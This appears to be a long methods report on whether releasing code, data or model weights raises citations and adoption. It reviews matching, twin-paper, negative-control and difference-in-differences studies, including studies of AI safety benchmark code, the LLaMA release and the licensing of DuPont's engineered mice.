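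### Matching papers that look alike

In matching, the analyst pairs each released paper with a similar unreleased paper, then compares outcomes within the pairs. This avoids assuming that citations follow a particular formula. It also shows when a fair comparison doesn't exist, because a paper with no close match drops out.

In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied whether posting a paper on arXiv before the review deadline helps it get accepted. Reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, but they can find out if it is already online. The researchers matched papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its decisions on both accepted and rejected papers.

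The researchers recorded 18 features of each paper and its authors, including the paper's topic, its length, its number of figures, how predictable its wording was to a language model, the authors' citation counts and the ranking of their institutions. An algorithm then matched each of the 1,486 papers that authors had posted early with one that had not been posted early. Each pair had to agree almost exactly on the year and number of authors and closely on the other numbers, and the two groups had to have the same mix of topics.

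The matched groups looked very similar. Before matching, 9.5% of the papers not posted early came from 2018, compared with 1.3% of those posted early. After matching, the figure was 1.3% in both groups. The early-posted papers still had about 2.13 times as many citations over three years as the papers they were matched with. Early posting, an important factor missed in the matching, or both could explain this gap. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the matching had probably missed a strong confounder such as quality.

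An analyst who matches papers on the text of their abstracts should first remove any sentences that link to the code. Only open papers have these links, so matches for them will be hard to find if the algorithm uses the whole abstract. The analyst should also use author features from before the release.

A paper's early citations may be the best feature to match on. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (2019) used this idea to study whether a paper's journal affects its citations. Citations to a preprint, before any journal publishes it, reflect the paper's appeal but not the journal's influence. Similarly, if authors post a paper in January and its code in July, citations from the first six months can't be an effect of the code.

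Early citations are a noisy measure, though. If citations arrive independently, a paper appealing enough to average two citations in six months still has about a 14% chance of getting none. It could then be matched with a paper that has no appeal. The journal study therefore has to estimate how closely early citations follow a paper's underlying appeal, rather than assume that papers with equal counts are equally appealing. The approach also fails for code released on the same day as the paper, because there is no earlier period to measure.

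### Twin papers

Two groups sometimes do similar work at the same time, notice each other's preprints, and cite each other. *Twin Papers* (Sato, Yamada and Kashima, 2022) treats any two papers that cite each other as twins. If one twin has some feature and the other doesn't, the difference between their citation counts gives a rough estimate of that feature's effect, and averaging over many pairs reduces the noise.

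Sato and colleagues found 87,396 pairs of twin papers in a database of computer science papers. In 84.8% of the pairs, both papers came out in the same year or in consecutive years. Twins also tended to have similar abstracts and authors who were close in the network of past collaborations. Some of the pairs with widely separated dates were mistakes, because the database had confused two papers with the same title.

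To test the method, the researchers chose a feature that should have no effect on citations, the word "learning" in a paper's title. They used papers from two conferences on theoretical computer science and two on machine learning. Papers at the machine-learning conferences have the word in their titles more often and receive more citations. In a simple comparison, papers with the word seemed to have about 10% more citations (an effect of 0.132 on a scale where each unit doubles citations). Comparing twins gave about 1% fewer (−0.017), close to the expected zero.

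This test is useful but easy to pass. The error in the simple comparison came from mixing two fields, and estimating separate effects for theory and machine learning would probably have removed most of it. The test doesn't show that twins are equal in quality.

Some of the other estimates suggest that they aren't. Among twins, longer papers had about 55% more citations, and papers that their own authors later cited had about 2.5 times as many. Padding a paper is unlikely to raise its citations that much. Researchers tend to follow a successful paper with sequels that cite it, so self-citation may be as much a result of success as a cause of it. Twins that came out earlier had about 12% fewer citations than their partners, and Sato and colleagues suspect that the later papers were better.

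Papers with a colon in the title had about 28% more citations. Sato and colleagues note that authors often use a colon after the name of a new method. If papers that introduce a method are more likely both to have such a title and to come with code, a difference in citations between twins with and without code could be due to the appeal of the method rather than the code.

The two inoculation prompting papers of 2025 would count as twins if each cites the other. A study of code release would need many such pairs in which only one paper has code, and these may be scarce. Sato and colleagues found few twins in data mining, which they attribute to conferences that bar authors from posting papers on arXiv during review. Twins also compete for citations, so the spillover that Gargouri and colleagues described for free articles could exaggerate the effect of code.

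### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that has the same confounders as the outcome of interest but that the treatment shouldn't affect. If the treatment appears to affect it, that is a sign of confounding. With further assumptions, the analyst can subtract this apparent effect from the estimated effect on the outcome of interest.

Elazar and colleagues used citations as a negative control for acceptance at ICLR. They labelled each paper as highly cited or not, according to whether its citations in the one, two or three years after its first appearance exceeded a threshold. The thresholds were the median, the top quarter and the top tenth, which gave nine versions of the control. The researchers assumed that early posting doesn't affect whether a paper becomes highly cited, so any remaining gap in citations between the matched groups must come from hidden quality. The estimate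 is then:

effect on acceptance = gap in acceptance − gap in being highly cited

For instance, if early-posted papers are 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted and 8 points more likely to be highly cited, the estimated effect on acceptance is the difference, 2 points. This is the same arithmetic as difference-in-differences, with the negative control (being highly cited) in place of an earlier measurement.

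Before correcting for hidden quality, Elazar and colleagues found that papers posted early were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted. After the correction, the estimate was below 4 points in seven of the nine versions, and four versions were not statistically significant. The researchers consider the three-year controls with the higher thresholds strongest. Those gave estimates of −2.63 points for the top quarter and 2.16 points for the top tenth, neither statistically significant.

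The subtraction works only if hidden quality changes both outcomes by similar amounts, which is doubtful when the threshold is the top tenth. A good but unexciting paper may be much more likely than a poor one to get into ICLR, but not much more likely to reach the top tenth for citations. The gap in citations would then be too small, so the correction would remove too little.

The larger problem is the assumption that early posting doesn't affect citations, because a study of open release is meant to test something close to that. Feldman and colleagues found that papers posted on arXiv before acceptance had 65% more citations in the following year than papers posted afterwards, controlling for author record, conference and time on arXiv. Elazar and colleagues reply that this study didn't control for quality and counted citations by calendar year, which favours papers that appeared earlier.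 They instead count citations from each paper's first appearance. They also doubt that authors gain many citations by posting early to claim credit for an idea, because they know of no study showing this.

These replies are reasonable, but they don't establish that the effect is zero. The 2.13-fold gap between matched papers could arise because hidden quality has a strong effect or because early posting brings more citations. Elazar and colleagues say that their assumption can't be checked. If early posting caused 3 of the 8 points in the example above, the true effect on acceptance would be 5 points, and subtracting all 8 would remove most of it.

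Elazar and colleagues also accept that getting into a conference may bring a paper more citations. If early posting helps papers get in, it then raises their citations indirectly, and citations are no longer a valid negative control. The method can still test whether early posting has any effect on acceptance, because the problem disappears if the effect is zero. If there is an effect, though, the estimate will tend to be too small, so a finding of little or no effect is weaker evidence than it looks.

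For a study of code release, the best negative controls are measured before the code is released, such as citations from the preceding months and reviewers' scores. If papers whose authors later released code already had higher scores, they were probably better papers. Similarly, citations to the authors' older papers could reveal differences in prominence. Citations that mention a paper only as background are less suitable, because code can bring a paper attention from people who never run it.

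A negative control can also miss confounding. If engineers reward practicality but reviewers don't, papers with and without code may get similar review scores even though the papers with code are more practical. Several different controls are therefore more convincing than one.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis leaves the estimate alone and asks how much hidden confounding it would take to explain it away. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, cites an estimate by Goyal and colleagues, who used matching and found about 20% more citations after authors created a GitHub project. The rate ratio is 1.2. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a simple measure for such results in 2017, the E-value:

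E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Here RR is the rate ratio. For 1.2, the E-value is 1.2 + √0.24, or about 1.69.

To interpret this number, think of a hidden confounder such as having an unusually practical method. It has two ratios. One is how many times as common practical methods are among papers with code as among papers without. The other is how many times as many citations practical papers get, compared with similar papers that aren't practical. If the two ratios are r and s, the largest rate ratio that the confounder can produce by itself is:

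r × s / (r + s − 1)

If r and s are equal, a hidden confounder would need a ratio of at least 1.69 with both release and citation to explain the whole 20% (a result of 1.2). If one ratio is larger, the other can be smaller. For example, a confounder that triples citations would need to be only 1.33 times as common among papers with code.

That requirement is easy to meet. In Strauss and colleagues' data, company papers on generative AI averaged about 3.5 times as many citations as university papers. In a study that didn't control for company authorship, this difference could account for a 20% gap if papers with code were only about 1.3 times as likely as other papers to come from a company. In the earlier example of a 10% effect that looked like 71%, prominence had ratios of 2.7 and 3. An E-value of 1.69 is more reassuring in a study that has already removed such differences, because the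 hidden confounder would then have to be something else.

Joshi and Croft's 16% estimate is also subject to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 27%. Treated as a rate ratio, the estimate has an E-value of about 1.6, but the lower end of the interval has an E-value of only about 1.28. Their regression doesn't include a measure of the authors' reputation, so a confounder of that strength is plausible.

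By the same formula, the ratio of 2.13 for the matched ICLR papers has an E-value of about 3.7. To explain the whole gap, as the negative-control design requires, hidden quality would have to be that strongly related to both early posting and citations, even among papers with similar texts and authors. This is possible, because the best papers get many times the citations of ordinary ones, but the requirement is strong enough to suggest that early posting itself may account for part of the gap.

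The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a different calculation for matched pairs. In an invented example of 100 pairs, the paper with code has more citations in 65. If code had no effect and each paper in a pair were equally likely to be the one with code, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 0.2% of the time. If the more citable paper instead had odds of 1.5 to 1 of being the one with code, a result of 65 or more would occur about 18% of the time. A modest preference for releasing code with the more citable paper could therefore easily explain the result.

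Neither calculation shows whether such a confounder exists. They also don't account for other sources of error, such as users of open code being easier to count, or a sample that includes only accepted papers.

### Ranking the methods

The table ranks the methods for a study of code release, starting with the one that leaves most uncontrolled.

| Method | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | Prominence, topic, quality and timing |
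| Regression or matching on recorded features | Quality and any part of prominence that the records miss |
| Twin papers | Differences in quality and prominence within each pair, and competition between the twins |
| Author and topic-by-year effects | The author's choice of which papers to release, and changes in prominence |
| The same effects plus citations or review scores from before the release | Quality that the early measures miss, and other events around the time of release |

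Author effects could be ranked ahead of twin papers. Twins control for topic and date more closely than any set of labels could, but one twin may come from a famous company and the other from a small university. In AI safety, the gap between companies and universities is so large that author effects probably remove more bias. With enough pairs, an analyst could compare twins and also control for each author's earlier record.

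A negative control measured after release, like the one in the ICLR study, is hard to place in this order. It could remove more of the bias from hidden differences in quality than any other method, but only if release doesn't affect the control itself. Measures from before the release avoid that problem, so they appear in the last row.

All of these methods need papers that anyone can read, so they can estimate only how much releasing code, data or weights adds to a public paper's adoption.

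## Are papers with released code used more?

For AI safety, the closest study to this question is by Chu and colleagues, who checked whether the code for safety benchmarks was public and tried to run it. They looked for every benchmark paper that appeared between 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and 1 November 2024 on three problems with language models: prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and hallucination (false statements that look correct). They found 31 and compared them with 382 other papers on the same problems, taken from four reading lists on GitHub. Authors had made a repository (project folder) public for 87% of the benchmark papers but only 44% of the others.

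### Testing the code by hand

Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, each tried to run the example scripts in every repository on a server with four high-end AI chips. They followed the authors' instructions and gave up on anything that still didn't run after four hours of setup and repairs. If one of them succeeded and the other failed, Chu and colleagues counted the success. The testing took more than 220 hours of work, and the paper's percentages correspond to these counts:

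- 12 benchmarks had code that ran as posted.
- 9 had code that ran after repairs.
- 3 had code that neither tester could run.
- 7 had no public code. Four of these had no repository, and three had one with only data or other materials.

According to the paper's summary, only 39% of repositories run without modification, but that figure is 12 out of 31 papers, including the seven without code. Of the 24 with code, 12, or 50%, ran without modification.

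The most common faults were mismatched versions of software libraries and file paths that didn't exist on the testers' machine. Even working code took about two hours on average to set up and run. Chu and colleagues also surveyed 42 safety researchers, and 32 said they typically spend less than two hours judging whether a repository is usable. Some of them probably give up on code that would have worked.

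### Runnable code and citations

Chu and colleagues measured adoption mainly by citation density (citations per day). Benchmarks with code that ran had a higher citation density than those without accessible code (p = 0.004). If the two groups didn't really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 0.4% of the time. Benchmarks that ran without repairs also had a higher density than those without code (p = 0.005), while those that needed repairs didn't differ significantly from them. When they grouped papers only by whether code and data were available, the difference was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.058).

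Only three benchmarks had code that wouldn't run, and they did not differ significantly from the benchmarks whose code ran, so the results don't show that researchers reward code that runs but not code that merely exists. The p-values of 0.004 and 0.058 measure the strength of the evidence for each gap and don't measure which gap is larger.

The groups are also very small. The comparison of runnable code with no code has 21 papers in one group and 7 in the other, so two or three unusual papers could change the result. Chu and colleagues required at least 25 papers per group when they compared benchmarks with other papers.

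The tests that relate code to citations cover only the 31 benchmarks, but the same data include 382 other papers, 168 with public code and 214 without. Comparing these two groups would show whether papers with public code are cited more in safety research generally. However, the people who compile reading lists may favour papers with code, which could cause the same collider bias as conference acceptance.

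### The authors' reputation

The benchmarks' citation counts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the highest h-index among their authors. If well-known researchers are also more likely to post working code, their reputation could explain some or all of the citation gap. Chu and colleagues found no significant correlation between authors' h-indices and measures of code style and upkeep, but badly written code can still run, so well-known researchers may still be more likely to post code that works.

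The two regressions in the paper's appendix can't separate the effect of reputation from the effect of working code, because neither includes both reputation and whether the code ran. One predicts citations from features of the authors and their institutions, and the other from code style and upkeep. The estimates are also unstable, with eight predictors and only 31 papers. In the first regression, citations rise with the authors' h-index but fall with their total citation count, which makes little sense because those two measures normally rise together.

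Chu and colleagues call these regressions exploratory and describe all their findings as correlations. They write that separating authors' prominence from the quality of their work is "beyond our scope and capability". Their study is therefore good evidence about the state of safety code, but it doesn't show how much releasing code increases adoption.

### Larger samples from machine learning

Machine learning as a whole has enough papers for firmer comparisons. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* compared same-year papers with and without code at three conferences from 2016 to 2021. In every year, the median NeurIPS paper with code had at least as many citations as the median one without it. The most cited 1% of NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2020 all had code. The other two conferences, on robotics and control theory, showed a similar pattern, but at most about 5% of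 their papers had code, so the researchers drew no firm conclusions from them.

Comparing papers from the same year removes most of the effect of age, but not the effects of authors and topics. Some of the gap may also exist because citations lead to code. Authors can post code after a paper becomes popular, and other people are more likely to write their own version of a popular method. If a NeurIPS paper contained no link to code, the researchers looked the paper up on Papers with Code, a site that matched papers with repositories, so a highly cited paper was more likely to count as having code.

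A checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019 is also close to a natural experiment. It encouraged authors to submit code, and the share of papers with code rose by 20.6 percentage points in a year. Comparing all papers before and after the checklist would avoid much of the selection bias, as with a university mandate, but the effect would be hard to see. If code raises a paper's citations by 20%, the 20.6-point rise would increase average citations per NeurIPS paper by only about 4%, and ordinary variation between years could easily hide that.

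Goyal and colleagues (2023) made a more careful estimate by comparing matched papers, and found that those with a GitHub repository got about 20% more citations. But *Eleven Years of BRACIS*, which cites this estimate, doesn't list the features they matched on or give a margin of error. Even closely matched papers could differ in quality, as the study of early posting at ICLR showed.

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, used machine-learning papers with a recorded attempt to reproduce their results independently. His model predicts each year's citations instead of the total. In simplified form:

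expected citations in year t = exp(a + b₁ × code + b₂ × reproduced + other features) × g^max(t − d, 0)

Here a sets the general level of citations, and "code" and "reproduced" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. After a delay of d years, a paper's annual citations grow if g is above 1 and fall if g is below 1. Papers can therefore age differently, which a single citation total would not show.

Both available code and successful reproduction were associated with higher citation rates. The model includes both, so more reliable results don't seem to fully explain why papers with code are cited more. But the model's other features, such as the number of tables and whether a paper appeared at a workshop, are poor substitutes for the authors' reputation. Raff also chose many of the papers out of personal interest, so they don't represent machine learning as a whole.

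### Which papers make a fair comparison?

Many papers involve no new software, so they have no code to release. Comparing them with papers that share code mixes the effect of sharing software with the effect of writing it. *An Analysis of the Effects of Open Science Indicators on Citations* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz, 2026) separates the two effects using records of whether each publication used, created or shared software. It covers publications from 2020 to 2022 with at least one author at a French institution. A publication counted as sharing software only if it had also created some, so the estimate for sharing compares publications that shared their software with publications that created software but did not share it.

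The full regression covers about 338,000 publications from all fields and controls for features such as date, field, language, number of authors and free access. Sharing software was associated with 13.5% more citations, and posting a preprint with 19% more. The software estimate was only 6.5% before the researchers added field, type of publication and several other controls. Adding controls can raise an estimate because some of the differences between papers put those with code at a disadvantage.

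The result for computer science is much smaller. Among journal articles in that field, those that created and shared software had 5.3% more citations than those that created it without sharing it. But articles that created software without sharing it had 5.2% fewer citations than articles that only used existing software. Articles that created and shared software therefore had about as many citations as otherwise similar ones that only used it (0.948 × 1.053 ≈ 1.00). For deciding whether to release code that already exists, the relevant figure is the apparent 5% benefit over not sharing it.

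These computer science estimates leave out conference papers, which are a large part of AI research, so they may not apply to safety work.

Earlier posting could explain most of the 19% estimate for preprints. Colavizza and colleagues counted citations in July 2024, about three years after the average publication date, so a paper posted as a preprint six months before publication had about 17% more time to collect them.

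### One paper with a thousand citations

*Eleven Years of BRACIS* shows how much a single paper can affect an average. The study compares 694 of the Brazilian conference's papers from 2015 to 2022. The 208 papers with a link to public code or data averaged 12.5 citations, 74% more than the 7.2 averaged by the 486 without one, but the median in both groups was 4.

Most of the difference comes from BERTimbau, a language model for Brazilian Portuguese whose paper had 1,008 citations. The study reports that the advantage disappears when the most cited papers are excluded, which implies that BERTimbau's paper was in the group with links. Without it, that group's average would be (208 × 12.5 − 1,008) / 207, or about 7.7 citations, close to the other group's 7.2.

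The study also used a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the papers by citations and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Because the test uses only ranks, BERTimbau, the top-ranked paper, has the same effect on the result whether it has 200 citations or 1,000. The test gave p = 0.47 both with and without the papers that had 100 or more citations, so it found no sign of an advantage even with the outliers included.

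Ignoring outliers can be a mistake, though. If releasing a model occasionally leads to a huge success like BERTimbau, a funder would want to count that success as part of the benefit. But with only one such paper, nobody can tell whether the release caused its success or whether Portuguese speakers needed a good language model.

Researchers can also limit the influence of outliers by capping citation counts. In *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers*, Heller, Rickman and colleagues (2019) capped citations at 50 a year, which changed the figures for only two of their 500 medical-imaging papers. They studied whether papers used public data and didn't estimate the effect of releasing code, but their reason for avoiding logarithms applies here too. Regressions on the logarithm of one plus citations, like the one for French publications, understate effects when many papers have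 few citations. If a paper goes from one citation to two, its citations double, but one plus its citations rises only 50%, from 2 to 3.

The BRACIS result doesn't rule out an effect from releasing code. The share of papers with links rose from 8.9% in 2015 to 57.3% in 2023, so papers with links tend to be newer. The comparison pools all the years, which could hide an advantage among papers of the same age. The study also counted any link to a site such as GitHub or Kaggle. Some of those links may point to data or tools the authors used rather than released, which would make a real effect look smaller.

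In the same study, preprints were more strongly associated with citations than code was. The 44 papers on arXiv had a median of 10 citations, compared with 4 for the rest, and the difference remained without the outliers. BRACIS proceedings are behind paywalls, so a preprint may be the only version that many people can read, and code may bring a paper few citations if people can't read the paper. The difference may also arise because authors who post preprints write stronger papers.

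### Adding a control for reputation

The French regression doesn't control for the authors' h-index, and Colavizza and colleagues call this omission its most significant limitation compared with their earlier work. Their 2024 study, mostly of articles from PLOS journals, did control for it. That study found about 20% more citations for papers with preprints but no statistically significant advantage for sharing code. One explanation is that well-known authors share code more often and that controlling for h-index removed their citation advantage.

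Colavizza and colleagues suggest instead that the new result differs because the French publications are more numerous and varied, but their appendix gives some reason to doubt this. They ran the new regression, again without the h-index, on about 2,800 articles that appear in both datasets. Sharing software was associated with about 19% more citations (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 36%). The advantage therefore appears even among articles from the older dataset when the regression leaves out reputation.

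This comparison doesn't cleanly test the role of reputation, because the 2,800 articles all have a French connection and the two projects detected shared code in different ways. A better test would run the same regression on the same articles with and without the h-index.

Mixing fields can cause similar confusion. Raff re-analysed data on whether papers in economics, psychology and social science were cited more when other researchers could reproduce their results. In a standard regression, reproducibility had no clear relationship with Google Scholar's citation counts but a strong one with Semantic Scholar's, even though the two sets of counts were closely correlated. Raff traced the problem to pooling fields with different citation rates. When he gave each field its own term in the regression, neither database showed a clear relationship in any of the three fields.

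### Code that exists and code that runs

Most of these studies didn't check whether the code worked. The French records rely on software that detects whether a paper's authors say they shared code. The BRACIS and NeurIPS studies looked for links. If broken code brings no extra users, these studies will underestimate the benefit of working code. For example, if working code raises citations by 20%, broken code adds nothing, and half of all repositories work, the average paper with code will have only 10% more citations.

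Code can also stop working after its release. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and counts 137 with stale GitHub repositories and 96 with stale Hugging Face datasets. Solanke doesn't define "stale", but it presumably means not updated for some time. Stale code isn't necessarily broken, and a finished dataset may never need an update. But most code depends on other software and can fail when that software changes.

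Chu and colleagues describe how this happened with OpenAI's Python library, which programs use to send requests to the company's models. Version 1.0 replaced the library's old commands with new ones. Of the 27 benchmark repositories, 21 used the library. Four of those used the old commands without specifying which version they needed. Another two mixed old and new commands, so no single version could run all of their code.

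One of the two testers repaired these failures by rewriting the commands according to OpenAI's guide, while the other added code to translate between versions or altered the library itself. Both repairs worked, but they could lead to different benchmark scores. Two papers that report results on the same benchmark may therefore have run slightly different tests, although both would count as adopters of the same artefact in a citation count.

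Code decay also limits how long a release affects adoption. If working code brings two additional users a month but breaks after 18 months, and nobody repairs it, it will have brought 36 in total. Someone who measured the first year and assumed the same rate for five years would predict 120.

It also makes Chu and colleagues' comparison harder to interpret. Code that failed their test may have worked at release, when early users would have tried it. And a popular benchmark may keep working because its users report faults and its authors fix them, in which case adoption would cause code to stay runnable. Chu and colleagues found no significant correlation between upkeep and adoption, which counts against that explanation, but with so few benchmarks they could have missed a moderate one.

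### How much of the gap survives?

The table compares the main estimates. Colavizza and colleagues' results appear on two lines because the figure for computer science is so different.

| Study | Papers | Citations with code | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, 2026 | 31 safety benchmarks | Higher if the code ran | Reputation uncontrolled; very few papers without code |
| Goyal and colleagues, 2023 | Matched papers | About 20% higher | Matches may differ in quality |
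| Raff, 2022 | Machine-learning papers with reproduction attempts | Higher | Papers partly chosen by personal interest |
| Colavizza and colleagues, 2026, all fields | About 338,000 French publications | 13.5% higher | Reputation uncontrolled |
| The same study, computer science | Journal articles | 5.3% higher | Reputation uncontrolled; no conference papers |
| The same group's study, 2024 | About 122,000 articles, mostly from PLOS journals | No significant difference | Little evidence about AI |
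| *Eleven Years of BRACIS*, 2026 | 694 Brazilian conference papers | Same median | Papers with links are newer |

At leading AI conferences, the raw advantage of papers with code is over 100%. Estimates with better controls range from about 20% to no detectable advantage. These studies cover different papers, so their estimates aren't strictly comparable, but the drop suggests that at least four-fifths of the raw gap comes from differences between the papers and their authors. The only study here that controls directly for authors' h-indices found no significant advantage, so the true average effect could be close to zero.

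The effect could also be higher than these estimates suggest, because they count broken code and mistaken links as releases. For AI safety, a modest positive effect on citations seems more likely than none, but no study has measured its size. The benchmarks in Chu and colleagues' study averaged about 35 citations a year. For a paper cited that often before its code came out, a 20% effect would add seven citations a year, and a 5% effect would add fewer than two.

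## What follows when a closed model, material or dataset is opened?

Every estimate of the effect of releasing code has to compare papers that differ in other ways. But when an owner opens a model, laboratory material or dataset that researchers already knew about, an analyst can compare its use before and after. The creators' earlier fame and the item's lasting quality are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a change in its use.

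This is an advantage when studying AI models, because companies choose which ones to open. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, analysed 86 language models. For every 10 points (out of 100) that a model scored above the best open model on a standard test, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Comparing open models with closed ones therefore tends to compare less capable models with more capable ones.

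### A four-cell example

Use of an item can also change for reasons unrelated to its opening. Difference-in-differences, which Ottaviani applied to library licences, adjusts for this by using a comparison group whose terms of access stayed the same.

In an invented example, a company has a classifier that detects dangerous requests. Outsiders can use it only through the company's website until the start of 2024, when the company releases the weights. The comparison group is similar classifiers that remain available only through their owners' websites.

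| | Papers using it in 2023 | Papers using it in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened classifier | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Average comparison classifier | 20 | 25 | +5 |

The estimated effect is 8 − 5 = 3 papers a year. The comparison classifiers were twice as popular to begin with, but the method uses only the changes.

It relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the release, use of the opened classifier would have changed by the same amount as use of the others. With Y(0) for adoption without release, and D = 1 for opened items:

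E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | D = 1] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | D = 0]

Nobody can check this directly, because the left side includes a 2024 in which the company kept the weights private.

"The same amount" can mean the same number of papers or the same percentage. The comparison classifiers gained 5 papers, or 25%. If the opened classifier would have gained 5 papers had it stayed closed, it would have reached 15, and the effect of opening it is 3 papers. If it would have grown by 25%, it would have reached 12.5, and the effect is 5.5. An analyst has to decide which assumption is more believable whenever the groups start at different levels. Studies of citations usually assume proportional growth.

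The assumption can fail in several ways. The company may open the classifier because interest in it is already growing. Researchers who know the release is coming may postpone their projects, which lowers the pre-release figure and exaggerates the rise. Users may also switch from the comparison classifiers to the opened one, which exaggerates the effect, as competition between free and paywalled articles does.

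An event study reveals some of these problems. For each week or year around the release, the analyst estimates how much the gap between the two groups differs from the gap just before the release, then plots the results. If the trends were parallel, the estimates for the periods before the release should all be close to zero.

Suppose instead that the gaps between the groups are −4, −2 and 0 in the three years before the release, then 2 and 4 in the two years after. The average gap is −2 before and 3 after, so a plain difference-in-differences gives an effect of 5. But the plot shows that the gap rose by 2 every year, with no change in that trend at the release, so the release probably had no effect. A flat line before the release is reassuring, but it isn't proof, since the groups could still have diverged at that moment for another reason.

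### The release of LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta introduced LLaMA, a large language model. It gave the weights only to researchers at universities, companies, governments and civil organisations, and only for non-commercial use. Habibi asked whether researchers just replaced older open models with LLaMA or also did more work.

Publications and patents appear too slowly to answer that, so Habibi counted weekly contributions on GitHub, which include changes to code, reviews of other people's code and reports of faults. The affected group was about 6,400 people who had contributed to the repositories of papers on language models, leaving out Meta's own staff. The comparison group was about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI. For each person i in week t, the outcome was the change relative to that person's own average before the release:

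(contributions of i in week t − average of i before release) / average of i before release

The data cover 21 weeks. In the week of the release, language-model researchers' activity fell, which Habibi attributes to people trying out the new model instead of working on existing projects. Activity then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. The main estimate, which leaves out the release week, is a rise of 120% compared with the other group. Habibi's estimates range from 40% to 140% across different methods and time windows.

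Public commits (code changes that anyone can see) rose too. Habibi found the increase mainly among academics, with no significant change for industry researchers. The estimates were 0.43 for academics and 0.27 for industry. But the 95% confidence interval for industry, about −0.12 to 0.66, includes the academic estimate, so the data don't establish that academics responded more.

### How much of the rise came from LLaMA?

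The event study shows that language-model researchers were already becoming somewhat more active than the comparison group before the release. When Habibi allowed each group its own straight-line trend, the estimate rose slightly, to 134%. A more flexible method, which weights the comparison group so that its earlier path resembles that of the language-model researchers, gave similar results. These checks make it unlikely that a steady earlier trend explains the rise, but they are less able to rule out a boom that was already speeding up.

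GPT-4 came out on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA. To exclude its influence, Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data that ended the day before. The rise was smaller but still large, and the daily plot showed no jump when GPT-4 appeared. Habibi also considered major conference deadlines. Only one, on 17 May, fell at a time when it could have affected the results, and activity was just as high the week after it.

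OpenAI began selling programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT on 1 March, five days after LLaMA's release, so a window that ends on 13 March can't separate their effects.

The comparison group is a bigger problem. Interest in language models surged in early 2023, and this would have affected people who maintain unrelated software much less. Subtracting their change therefore leaves most of the surge in the estimate. If the surge alone would have raised language-model researchers' activity by 80%, only 40 of the 120 percentage points would be due to LLaMA. Habibi chose not to use other AI researchers for comparison because language models affected them too. That is a fair objection, but a second estimate using such a group would have shown how much the choice matters.

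The list of language-model researchers may add to the problem. Habibi built it from a database of papers downloaded in January 2024. If the list includes people whose first paper on language models came out after LLaMA, some of them are in the affected group because they were active in the spring of 2023, and their activity would have risen then with or without LLaMA.

The size of the rise also depends on how one averages. Suppose one researcher makes 10 contributions a week before and after the release, and another goes from 0.5 to 1.7. Their changes are 0% and 240%, which average 120%, but their combined output rises only from 10.5 to 11.7, or about 11%.

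Something similar seems to have happened in the real data. Using raw counts, Habibi estimated 0.78 extra contributions per person per week, and a count regression gave 1.133. The 1.133 is most plausibly a rate ratio, meaning 13% more contributions. If it were a log coefficient, contributions would have tripled, and an increase of 0.78 a week would imply that people had averaged fewer than 0.4 a week beforehand. Habibi considers these results consistent with the main ones, and they do agree in direction, but 13% is the better guide to how much more work people did in total.

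Habibi acknowledges most of these limits, including "the difficulty in making causal claims" when the field was so active and nobody had data on who was using LLaMA. He says the study demonstrates that opening a model can stimulate research, and he doesn't claim to measure the precise effect. Even that may be slightly too strong, because the study shows convincingly that language-model researchers became busier after the release but can't show how many of them were using LLaMA.

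### Mice that became easier to get

Biologists have had cleaner natural experiments. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Oncomice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch a gene on or off in one type of tissue. DuPont restricted academic use of both and claimed rights over what researchers developed with them. The NIH then negotiated agreements that let academics use Cre-lox mice from July 1998 and Oncomice from July 1999 under a simple, free licence. A non-profit supplier distributed the animals.

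*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracks citations to the journal article that introduced each mouse. Researchers who use a mouse normally cite that article, so these citations are much closer to adoption than ordinary ones. The agreements affected 130 of the articles, 28 on Cre-lox mice and 102 on Oncomice. The comparison group was 2,041 articles on mice whose availability didn't change. Most of those mice were knock-out mice, which have a disabled gene. A patent covered knock-out mice too, but its owner, the University of Utah, never enforced it.

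The regression has a fixed effect for each article and terms for its age and the calendar year, much like McCabe and Snyder's model for journal volumes. It also treats the first two years of each agreement separately, because new experiments take time to reach print. After that, citations to the affected articles were 30% higher than they would otherwise have been. The gain was 22% in the first three years and 43% later.

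The case for a causal effect depends on the timing and scope of the agreements. Academics had complained about DuPont's terms for years, but Murray and colleagues argue that nobody could predict when an agreement would come or what it would cover. Scientists therefore had little reason to postpone projects. The agreements also covered two whole technologies, so the NIH didn't pick out individual mice that were about to become popular.

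The tests for earlier trends support this, with some reservations. *Économie de la science* (Aghion, 2016), a lecture that includes the study's results, gives a version that allows the affected articles their own trend. Before the agreements, that trend was 0.3% a year and not statistically significant. Afterwards, citations were 14.5% higher at first, and the gain grew by about 5% a year. Murray and colleagues also estimated the gap year by year and found no significant rise before the agreements, but they warn that these estimates are imprecise because so few articles were affected.

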